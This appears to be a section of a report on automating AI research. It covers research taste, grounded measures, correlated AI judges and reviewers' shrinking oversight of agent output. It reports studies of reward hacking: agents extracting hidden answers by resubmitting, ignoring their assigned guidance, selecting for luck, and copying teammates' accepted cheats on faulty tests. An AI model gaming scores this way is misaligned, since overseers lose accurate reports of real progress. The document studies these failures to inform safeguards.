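The human figure needs some care because Baig and colleagues deliberately kept the pairs on which people were likely to agree. Before the discussions, and without any filter for confidence, researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons, barely better than chance. In 17% of disagreements, one of the researchers had simply misread the proposal. But in 23% they had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently. Experienced people seem to agree on which proposals are clearly good or bad once they have talked them over, but they agree much less about the rest.

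The models' failures look partly fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though their instructions warned against this. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, when guessing would have got about half. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real, but its size isn't known precisely.

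Models seem better at producing ideas than at choosing between them. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, forecast their outcomes and ranked them. Separate agents then tried to run all 415 experiments. AI auditors and novelty judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. Only 5% opened a new direction, and 44% matched obvious follow-ups that models had listed after reading only the paper. For one paper, the four larger models all proposed the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or as teams.

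The models picked the auditors' favourite experiment 38% of the time, against 20% for a random pick. Always taking the experiment the model wrote down first worked about as well, so the result is weak evidence of taste. Kanke had no human researchers to compare with, and people might do no better. All the ratings came from AI systems, and the auditors had seen how each experiment turned out before they judged its value.

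### Learning from a field's past choices

Models can learn what research communities value from records such as citations. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked that paper in both orders. Training raised the accuracy of an open model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

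It did just as well on papers published after its training data ended. It also predicted with 88.5% accuracy which of two papers got better reviews at a machine-learning conference, though it had never trained on reviews. A version trained only on computer science improved in mathematics and physics too. Some of what these models learn therefore seems to be general, not just a list of fashionable topics.

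Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge to teach another model to propose ideas. A panel of three AI models rated the trained model's ideas above the untrained version's about four times out of five. Nobody carried out the ideas, which is a serious gap. Kanke describes earlier work in which experts rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than people's, but the advantage disappeared once researchers carried them out.

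Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to using citations as a guide to the quality of an idea, because citations take years to accumulate and also reflect the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. Gong and colleagues instead trained models on journals' decisions. A model reads a short pitch containing the research question and theory, but no results, and predicts which of four journal tiers published the work. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

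When rating pitches for management research, 11 leading models averaged 31.1%. A panel of 48 journal editors and board members reached 41.6% by majority vote, excluding ties. The best trained model, small enough to train in about an hour on one chip, reached 59.2%. The 11 untrained models rated pitches far too highly, and six never put one in the lowest tier. In the other seven social sciences, the best trained models scored between 55.0% and 85.5%.

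This doesn't show that a small model has better taste than 48 editors, because the model had thousands of examples of which tier each pitch ended up in, while the editors relied on their own sense of quality. Gong and colleagues also treat the tier as only a proxy for quality. The model may also have learned the house style of good journals. When they shortened the pitches, one small trained model's score fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. A larger model's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so style can't be the whole explanation.

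Taste learned this way also goes out of date. When a model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 judged recent pitches, it rated about 50% too many as exceptional, because the top journals had become harder to get into. AI research changes faster than management research, so a model trained on past choices in AI research would probably go out of date sooner.

### Why the results diverge

A model can apparently beat the best of a group of experts at choosing experiments but be close to guessing when choosing between proposals. The use of newer models in some tests doesn't fully explain the difference, because the same model, Claude Opus 5.0, was roughly level with the experts on four of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, with a multiplier of 1.12, and near chance on Baig and colleagues' pairs of proposals.

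The main difference is probably whether the model can learn from experimental results. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, a model that proposes a bad experiment gets a disappointing score and can try something else an hour later, so it can make up for mediocre judgement by learning quickly from its mistakes. A model that compares two proposals gets one attempt, about work that nobody has done. The "right" answer is also just what a confident researcher preferred, so a wrong answer gets the same score whether the model has poor judgement or gives more weight to novelty than the researcher did.

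Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the score on those four tasks. The models knew roughly what they had to achieve but not how it would be measured. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores. Still, the drops are in the expected direction, and real research rarely comes with a clean score. In almost every run, the models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on some of its own training data that it had set aside, and the results often predicted the real score poorly.

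The experiments with citations and journals fit the same explanation. They turned a vague judgement into a question with a recorded answer, which models then learned with few resources. So models seem capable of judgement that is hard to put into words, but they need a record of good and bad choices to learn from. AI companies have such a record for small experiments, and every run adds to it. They have very few examples of choosing a major research direction, and it takes years to find out whether each choice was good.

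### Whether taste keeps people in control

The argument that people will stay in control because models lack taste rests on four premises:

1. Progress in AI depends on research taste.
2. Models have much less of it than people.
3. Companies will therefore leave the decisions that need taste to people.
4. Whoever makes those decisions controls model development.

Progress may depend on taste less than researchers like to think. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. This work also takes taste, since somebody has to decide which fix to try and a bad choice wastes computing, but models are now good at that kind of taste. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, a model beat the experts without inventing anything. They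 warn, however, that progress could slow once the easy improvements run out, and original ideas would then matter more. The first premise is therefore fairly secure for choosing experiments, where models are catching up or ahead, and much less secure for the big choices where people may still lead.

It is also doubtful that models will continue to lack taste. Anthropic suggests that taste may be another skill that models are bad at for a while and then learn, as they learned to explain jokes. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months supports this, as do the results of training on citations and journals.

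Others might answer that scaling, meaning more computing power and data, can't produce the very best judgement, which is one of the reasons Anthropic gives for a possible stall. Getting past that barrier would require a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer. There is a decent case for this view, because great researchers are often those who disagree with the field and turn out to be right, while a model trained to predict what the field will cite or publish learns to agree with it. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers get few citations at first.

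But that is a weakness of only one source of training data. A model could also learn from the outcomes of its own experiments, which don't depend on the field's opinion. And most of a company's decisions don't need a great researcher. Even if models matched competent researchers but never surpassed them, they would take over most of the decisions people make now, and only a few exceptional researchers would still supply judgement.

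For now, companies leave the large decisions to people. OpenAI reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. This is weak evidence, because planning takes few words, but people also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Kanke cites a METR review of agents inside four frontier companies, which found no evidence that any of the companies relied on agents to set research agendas. A later METR review of Anthropic, which Globaia summarises, found that AI was mainly helping researchers, though they reported "signs of life" of something more autonomous.

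Companies could still hand these decisions to models before the models have good taste. An agent that costs a thirtieth as much as an expert is attractive even if it chooses somewhat worse, so long as the experiments are cheap. On a very large training run, a bad choice wastes far more than a researcher's salary, so companies will probably delegate small decisions first and keep people on the biggest ones. But the small decisions shape the big ones. When a person chooses between two designs for the next model, agents may already have chosen all the experiments that made those two look best.

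The weakest premise is that making these decisions amounts to control. Suppose a researcher's agents bring her twenty results a day and she picks three to pursue. Her picks are excellent and the company couldn't do without her, but she doesn't know which results the agents left out, hasn't read the code, and may have no authority to stop a run. She sets some of the direction but controls little else. Anthropic expects people to spend most of their time setting directions, which is a small fraction of the work, and each person to steer far more work than before. That would make each person more important but leave them less attention for each decision.

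Research taste is a judgement about what will work. It doesn't cover whether something is safe or whether anyone should build it, so a researcher with excellent taste might find the quickest route to a model that nobody can oversee.

Being needed does give people some power. If a company can't make progress without certain researchers, it has to take them seriously when they refuse to work on something they think is dangerous. This check doesn't depend on any law or policy, but only a small number of employees have this power, and they may prefer to use it for other purposes. They would also lose it as models caught up with them, at about the time the models became most capable and so hardest to oversee.

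A model with better taste than any person wouldn't necessarily end human control, either. The head of a chip company can control work that she couldn't do herself, partly because her engineers can explain it. Models with learned taste may not be able to explain their choices well. Gong and colleagues' best models produced only a label, and a model they trained to reason before answering did worse, at 40.3%. People who relied on such a model would have to judge its choices by their results, which would require a measure of success they had good reason to trust.

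## What counts as an improvement: value functions and their grounding

AI research needs a measure of success at the end of a project, to settle whether the new model is better than the old one. It also needs one much earlier, to estimate whether unfinished work deserves more time, because no company has the resources to finish everything it starts. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, a rule that makes such estimates is called a value function.

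### From chess positions to research projects

In reinforcement learning, a system moves from one state to another and collects rewards on the way. The value of a state *s* is the total reward the system can expect from there on:

*V*(*s*) = E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + … | the system is now in state *s*]

Here *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the later rewards, and E means the average over all the ways things might go, given how the system behaves. Many versions give less weight to distant rewards. If a chess program gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, the value of a position is the program's chance of winning from it.

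The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever also uses chess to explain value functions in his interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. A player who loses a piece by mistake knows the move was bad without finishing the game. Language models often learn without such an early signal. A model may take hundreds of thousands of steps to produce a solution, and the solution's grade then serves as the training signal for every step. With a good value function, a model that recognises a dead end after a thousand steps can immediately learn to avoid the choice that led there. Sutskever thinks that training can achieve the same things without a value function, only more slowly.

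People also use "value function" loosely for a researcher's sense of whether a line of work is promising. The state is then everything the team has built and learned so far, and the reward is a better model, perhaps a year away. The comparison is inexact, since nobody has listed the possible states and a researcher can't run millions of trials to learn their values. But much of research taste is estimating from partial results how promising a line of work is.

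Good estimates sometimes contradict the latest evidence. Sutskever says a "top-down belief" about how AI ought to work keeps him going when experiments fail, because the idea may be right and the code may have a bug. Such a belief could also keep a researcher working on a bad idea for years. He also says that hunger, if it counts as a value function, guides people badly now that food is abundant. An estimate can be reliable in the conditions that shaped it and misleading elsewhere, and a researcher can find this out only by comparing it with results.

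### Sources of grounding

A measure is grounded if people check it against something outside the system they are trying to improve, such as an experiment, a proof or informed human judgement. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) define grounding more strictly: a reward is grounded only if it comes from the consequences of an action. For example, someone who eats a cake and reports how it tasted supplies a grounded reward, while an expert who reads the recipe and expects it to work is prejudging it. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement limits what a system can learn, because the system can't discover a strategy that its rater undervalues.

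Under the broader definition, expert judgement counts as grounding, but it is weaker than most alternatives. The sources below are in rough order from hardest to easiest to fool.

| Source | What it provides | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs and tests | A computer checks the work against an exact statement or a set of cases | The statement or cases may omit what people care about |
| Experiments | A model with the change does better than one without it | The gain may be luck, or may disappear in larger models |
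| Later real-world results | The finished system does its job better | Results arrive late, after many other things have changed |
| Expert judgement | An informed person examines the work | Experts disagree and may undervalue unfamiliar ideas |
| Another model's opinion | A model prefers the new version | The model may share the builder's errors |

Chen and colleagues propose a similar hierarchy of signals, with proof checkers at the top and a model's confidence in its own answers at the bottom. They observe that self-improvement has gone furthest where the signal is strongest, but call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The strongest signals also cover the fewest tasks. A proof can establish that a program never crashes, but not that a chatbot gives good advice. Real-world results are slow and hard to interpret, but the other signals are supposed to predict them.

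Even a little grounding can make a large difference. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. Without an outside check, each round changed the work less than the one before, and the amount of new information fell by 55% as the models mostly reworded what they had. A single verification step in the third round restarted progress.

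A grounded measure can still be a bad goal. Silver and Sutton's examples of grounded signals include profit and "likes". A company could raise either one while making its product worse for people. They suggest letting user feedback adjust which signals a system pursues. People would then keep some control over the goal even if the system did most of its learning alone.

### Choosing the best of a thousand

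A weak measure does more damage when there are many candidates to choose from. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes to a training method. Their true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds are within 1 of the average. A judge scores each change, and the lab adopts the highest-scoring one. Each score is the true effect plus a random error with a standard deviation of σ.

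A perfect judge would pick a change about 3.24 better than average, since that is where the best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve typically falls. Errors spread the scores out, so the winning score rises:

*apparent advantage = 3.24 × √(1 + σ²)*

But on average only a fraction 1 / (1 + σ²) of that advantage is real:

*real advantage = 3.24 / √(1 + σ²)*

| Judge's error (σ) | How much better the winner looks | How much better it is |
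|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

The highest-scoring change wins partly because it is good and partly because its score was lucky. Luck matters more when the judge is noisier, so the noisiest judge tends to give the winner the most impressive score.

Producing more candidates is an inefficient way to make up for the judge's error. With a million changes and an error of 2, the winner looks 10.9 better than average but is only 2.2 better, slightly worse than choosing from 1,000 with an error of 1. Halving the judge's error therefore helps more here than producing a thousand times as many ideas. AI agents have made ideas easy to produce, so a lab would often do better to spend additional money on improving the judge.

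A lab can also use the formula in reverse to estimate how large the judge's errors are. If its winners keep half of their apparent advantage on a fresh, accurate test, the judge's errors are about as large as the real differences between the changes. If they keep a fifth, the errors are twice as large.

In this example the winner is always better than average, however bad the judge is, but this depends on the judge's errors being random. Chen and colleagues cite research on reward models (models that learn to score other models' outputs) in which, as a system optimised its score, the true quality of its outputs first rose and then fell. The highest scores may eventually go to outputs that benefit from the judge's mistakes.

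### When the judge shares the builder's errors

An obvious remedy is to use several judges, since the average of four independent judges with an error of 2 has an error of only 1. AI judges are far from independent, however. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Hossain and colleagues had a panel of ten judges, built from five small open models, choose the better of two answers. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. If each judge in the example above had an error of 2, ten independent judges would raise the winner's real advantage from 1.4 to 2.7, while ten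 judges with this correlation would raise it to 2.2.

The leading models were more accurate, but their errors were also more correlated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. As a panel with error correlation ρ grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1/ρ, so a thousand judges with a correlation of 0.56 would be equivalent to fewer than two.

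The leading models' majority vote was still the most accurate that Hossain and colleagues tested on those questions, at 93.3%. The effective number measures how much independent evidence a panel provides, not how often it is right. On a second set of questions, about safety, a mixed panel that included the weaker open models did best, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Adding weaker judges is therefore worth trying where the strong ones are often wrong.

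Earlier evidence supports this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and warns that as models improve, their mistakes become more alike while people find those mistakes harder to spot and rely more on AI to find them.

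Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark the others'. The judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. In model development, the stronger model is often the successor. A model that marks its successor this way would penalise it on the questions where it had improved.

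Shared errors do the most harm over several generations. Suppose the builder and the judge both mistake a confident tone for quality. Each candidate's score is now its true quality plus its confidence, each with a standard deviation of 1, and there is no random error. Picking the best of 1,000 raises both quality and confidence by 2.3. After ten generations, quality and unwarranted confidence have each risen by 23, while the judge's scores have risen by 46.

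Random errors of the same size would also let quality rise by 23, but a fresh measurement of the final model would then show a gain of about 23, because luck doesn't carry over from one measurement to the next. Confidence is a trait of the model, so the same judge will report 46 however often anyone repeats the test. The builder makes this worse if it also proposes mostly confident candidates, since the judge then has few others to choose from. If overconfidence does more harm as it grows, later generations could eventually be worse than earlier ones even though their scores keep rising, and only a judge with different errors, such as a person who checks the facts, would notice.

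### Two goals that people set

People can avoid much of this by setting the goal and the measure themselves, as Anthropic did in its code-speed test and its weak-to-strong project.

In the code-speed test, speed-ups rose from about 3-fold to 52-fold, as measured by a clock. A clock can't share a model's errors, so this improvement is about as well grounded as any in AI research. The correctness checks are weaker, because code can pass them while breaking something they don't cover. The test also measures only speed, so a company that wants a better model still has to decide how much speed matters.

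The weak-to-strong project had a less direct measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents train a strong model under a weak one's guidance, mainly to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But the researchers had spent their week tuning four existing methods, so the comparison doesn't show what they could have invented in the 800 hours the agents had. Wen and colleagues kept the correct answers on a separate server, which returned only a score for each submission.

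The agents still found ways to cheat through reward hacking, which means raising a score by means that don't serve its purpose. On maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the weak model's guidance. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, although they were meant to learn from the weak model's judgement. Agents also extracted correct answers from the server by changing one answer, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. Others trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting points, then used the top scorer to train the next generation, so they were repeatedly selecting for luck.

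Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these hacks, and agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions stopped the hacks only when agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers disqualified the hacks they found, so the 97% doesn't depend on those.

The best method also worked on tasks that the agents hadn't used to develop it, though less reliably. It recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in maths but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the model improved by half a point, which could easily have been chance.

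Anthropic describes the method it tried on Sonnet 4 as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap. The method that recovered 97% may therefore never have been tried in production. Wen and colleagues also suspect that the attempt failed because of their own simple way of reading the model's preferences. One failed attempt is weak evidence that such methods don't scale, but it is a good reason not to count a result as an improvement in Claude until someone has tested it on Claude.

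### Cheating that spreads between agents

The agents in that project shared their findings and code, so each could use tricks that others discovered. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested the effects of such sharing. Most of the 20,111 agents in the experiments were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail that test. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy a particular test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

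When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. An automatic check had accepted the cheat, as it did any code that passed the visible tests.

Vaid then had another copy of the same model review the submissions, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Being the same model as the agents evidently didn't stop it from catching the cheats, perhaps because this kind of cheating is easy to recognise by reading the code. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the agents that then saw one cheated anyway.

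Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a working method. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so permission matters. The remaining 68% suggests that the method matters too, since a rejected cheat still shows an agent how to pass the test. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before a cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed the cheat without a label, and 82% if it was marked as accepted.

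Cheating doesn't always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites other research in which an older Claude model copied cheats more readily than a GPT model. Agents also cheated less when the context changed. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated in 39% of cases.

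These experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The agents' weights stayed fixed, so they learned nothing permanently from what they saw. But if a company trains its next model on work that an automatic check has accepted, the model could learn any cheats in that work. Vaid leaves open whether the effect would last, which is probably the most important question for a company whose agents both do the work and produce the training data.

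### Whether improvement gets lost along the way

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks losses like these will prevent runaway self-improvement, which would require each round of improvement to make the next one larger without friction building up. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models are becoming central to AI development, but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

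Small losses in each generation can make progress level off instead of accelerating. Suppose each generation's gain is *r* times the previous one. If *r* is above 1, the gains keep growing. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate. If it is below 1, the gains shrink and their total is limited. For example, if the first gain is 10 points and *r* is 0.8, the total never exceeds 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 points.

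Lambert expects losses mainly because agents are good at improving one number, while building a leading model means improving many at once. Lower error on a test doesn't always make a model more useful. He says that in the later stages of training, more than 90% of the difficulty is in getting the last 1–3% of performance, particularly without damaging the model elsewhere. He remembers similar excitement about automated model design during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed his job.

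He also expects diminishing returns from adding agents, because copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas and few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. When Wen and colleagues gave their agents no starting directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar approaches and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers. Giving each agent a vague direction of its own largely solved this problem, so the loss may be easy to avoid.

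Lambert's remaining source of friction is the politics of deciding who gets computing power. He thinks this will never disappear, because companies are unlikely to let AI systems run experiments from start to finish on billions of dollars' worth of chips. This friction is useful for control because it keeps people in charge of which large projects go ahead, for as long as companies choose to accept the delay.

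The best reply to Lambert is that much AI research has goals that computers can check. Faster code, cheaper training and fewer crashes are all easy to measure, and Anthropic argues that most progress comes from this kind of incremental work. A proof checker rejects false results, so a system that learns to prove theorems can go through many rounds without accepting a false improvement. Lambert agrees that better infrastructure lets researchers run more experiments. Those experiments may produce further improvements, including to the infrastructure.

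The reply is convincing for the parts of research that have such goals. Models have also become good enough at choosing experiments that the intuition of a few top researchers seems a weaker limit than Lambert supposed. That doesn't mean the whole loop will speed up. Somebody still has to decide whether a faster but slightly less honest model is an improvement, and they can't decide that with a clock or a proof checker. A company that lets agents pursue whatever it can measure may make rapid progress on those measures and neglect the rest. Lambert's losses would then appear as a growing gap between the scores and what people wanted from the model.

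### What a lab could require

A lab could start by making named people responsible for every goal and score that agents work towards. Agents could propose new measures, but only those people could adopt them or change the scoring code, which would run on machines the agents can't write to. The same people would also have to decide when to retire a goal. Chen and colleagues point out that a system can have an honest judge and stable results and still be working on a question that is no longer worth answering. Detecting this requires judging the system from outside, because every measure inside it is based on the assumption that the question is worth answering.

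The lab could also keep some tests hidden from the agents. The weak-to-strong project found that hiding the answers isn't enough, because every score an agent gets back reveals a little about them. The final test should therefore use questions that no agent has submitted answers to, and the lab should replace them after a few uses. The questions should also come from different subjects, since some of Wen and colleagues' agents found shortcuts that also worked on harder questions of the same kind. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record would also make sense, though nobody has yet shown that this stops them from spreading.

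Finally, the lab could regularly check whether its measures reflect real improvements. Each month it might test a random sample of the changes it had adopted, on a full-sized model or with real users, and calculate how much of the apparent gain remained. If the share fell below a level set in advance, agents' results would stop counting as improvements until people had repaired the measure. For AI judges, Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. Full-sized tests are expensive, but a company that skips them may spend far more building its next model around gains that aren't real.

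People would still need to look at how the agents got their results, because a new hack may pass every test the designers thought of. Wen and colleagues could follow what their agents had done, and checking the ideas took them far less time than inventing them would have. They expect agents' work to become harder to follow and check if companies reward agents only for outcomes, and suggest training agents to produce work that people can understand.

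## Whether researchers understand the work they approve

Even clearly written work takes time to read, and agents produce it much faster than people did. The typical engineer at Anthropic merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If the time spent reading stayed the same, people could read only an eighth of that code as carefully as before. An engineer who used to review code for an hour a day would need eight hours to keep up, which is a full working day.

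An eighth may be too pessimistic for code, because counting lines overstates how much there is to understand, but it may be far too optimistic for research as a whole. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) considers 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or about a trillion tokens a day together. A thousand researchers who spent 40 hours a week only reading, at 250 words a minute, would read about 100 million words a day. The agents would produce about 10,000 times as much, and Lermen expects the ratio to reach a million by 2030 as computing power grows.

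Most of those tokens would be the agents' intermediate reasoning, and researchers never read every thought of their human colleagues either. But even if the agents ran at a tenth of that speed and only one token in a hundred mattered, they would still produce ten times as many important tokens as the thousand researchers could read.

### Evidence from code review

Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which colleagues can read and comment on before it merges. Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests in 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. By the later period, the median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code.

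In early 2024 reviewers left almost four comments per thousand lines. In June 2026 they left 1.4 (36% of the earlier rate) on changes that showed signs of AI use and 1.8 (46%) on other changes.

Longer changes account for most of the fall. Bodkin and colleagues' totals work out to an average of about 1.5 comments per reviewed change in early 2024 and about 1.1 in June 2026, whether or not AI was used. Over the same period, the average length of a change grew from roughly 370 lines to 600, or 770 for AI-assisted changes. Reviewers seem to be giving each change only slightly less attention than before.

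Comments are an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer may read carefully and find nothing to say, and automated tools may now make the minor comments that people used to make. The line counts also include software-generated files, which few people read closely.

The share of changes that got any human review fell much less. It stayed near 80% for changes without detected AI use. The share for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors instead of pull requests. The exception was 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, which is usually a sign of automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the June figure was 44%, so some of the decline comes from newer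 projects that review fewer of these changes.

Open-source projects may not be a good guide to frontier labs. Bodkin and colleagues point out that public contributors have reasons to hide their use of AI, and some tools leave no trace, so the "other" changes surely include AI-written code. They found signs of AI in only 17% of pull requests by the end, while Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code. If more automation leads to less review, the labs could be in a worse position than these projects. But lab engineers work on shared systems with people they know, and can ask a change's author what it does. No frontier lab publishes figures on how well its staff understand what agents produce, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

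### What people in the labs say

Some lab staff say they and their colleagues are losing their understanding of the work. Daniel Selsam, who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years, wrote in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (September 2026) that researchers are becoming less able, and less willing, to take "true ownership" of work that the models drive. He added that he barely looks at raw code any more, and that colleagues increasingly depend on the models even to see what is going on. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what another has produced. Roon said people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier.

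Anthropic quoted an employee who said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These accounts come from a few people who chose to speak, and Selsam was writing to warn the public. He also says that AI hasn't yet sped up interpreting ambiguous experiments the way it has sped up coding, so people still do some of the work that most needs understanding at their own speed.

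Surveys of ordinary developers give a more mixed picture. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that with AI they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do, felt less in control of its design, and spent less time stepping through it with a debugger or reviewing other people's changes. They found and fixed bugs about as often as before. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 37% described doing work that had previously been beyond them. Many had picked up new skills in the process. But the survey question was about what AI let them do that they couldn't do before, so their answers were unlikely to show what they had lost.

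Messeri and Crockett warn in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI tools can also leave scientists believing they understand more than they do. If so, the confidence staff feel about their agents' work is weak evidence that they understand it, and someone has to test whether they do.

### How delegation affects skill

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran such a test as a randomised experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year. None of them knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several jobs at once. Each participant had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant in a sidebar that could write the correct code on request, and the other had no AI. Everyone then took a quiz without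 AI on the ideas they had just used.

The AI group averaged 50% and the group that coded by hand averaged 67% (Cohen's *d* = 0.738, *p* = 0.01). The gap was about three quarters of the typical spread in scores, so if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who coded by hand would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The score gap was widest on debugging questions, and debugging is much of what a person needs to supervise code written by someone else.

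Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. According to Anthropic, the seven participants who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. The twelve who relied on it to write or debug the code averaged under 40%. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. But participants chose their own approaches, so better learners may simply have chosen better ones.

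The quiz came straight after the task, so the experiment can't show how long the difference lasts. It also tested people on something new to them, while a senior researcher who approves an agent's work usually knows the field. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) likewise found that coding agents raise productivity and harm understanding.

Experience may not protect senior researchers for long. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge discussed industrial plants where operators who had once run a process by hand now monitored automatic controls. They still had to handle emergencies, which take more skill than routine work, but their skills faded because they no longer practised them through that routine work. Bainbridge also saw that the first operators of an automated plant might supervise it well because they had once run it by hand, but that later operators would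 lack that experience.

Both problems could arise in AI research. One Anthropic employee had gone about five months without writing any code. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a "skill pipeline problem" in which AI takes over the bug fixes and small features that junior developers used to learn from, and companies won't notice the resulting shortage of senior developers until 2030–2035. Frontier labs can hire people who are already experienced, so they will probably face the decay of existing skills first.

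That decay can be fast for a particular system. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey on a student team that, by the seventh or eighth week of its project, couldn't make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together.

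### A minimum level of understanding

No supervisor can understand everything, so a lab needs some idea of how much understanding is enough. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the least a person in a particular role must understand about a task to oversee it meaningfully while AI does much of the work.

The person needs three abilities, and strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. Verification means finding faults in output that looks plausible. Reconstruction means rebuilding the reasoning behind the output under time pressure, without an AI summary. Boundary awareness means recognising when the task has gone outside its safe limits and someone should stop it or call for help.

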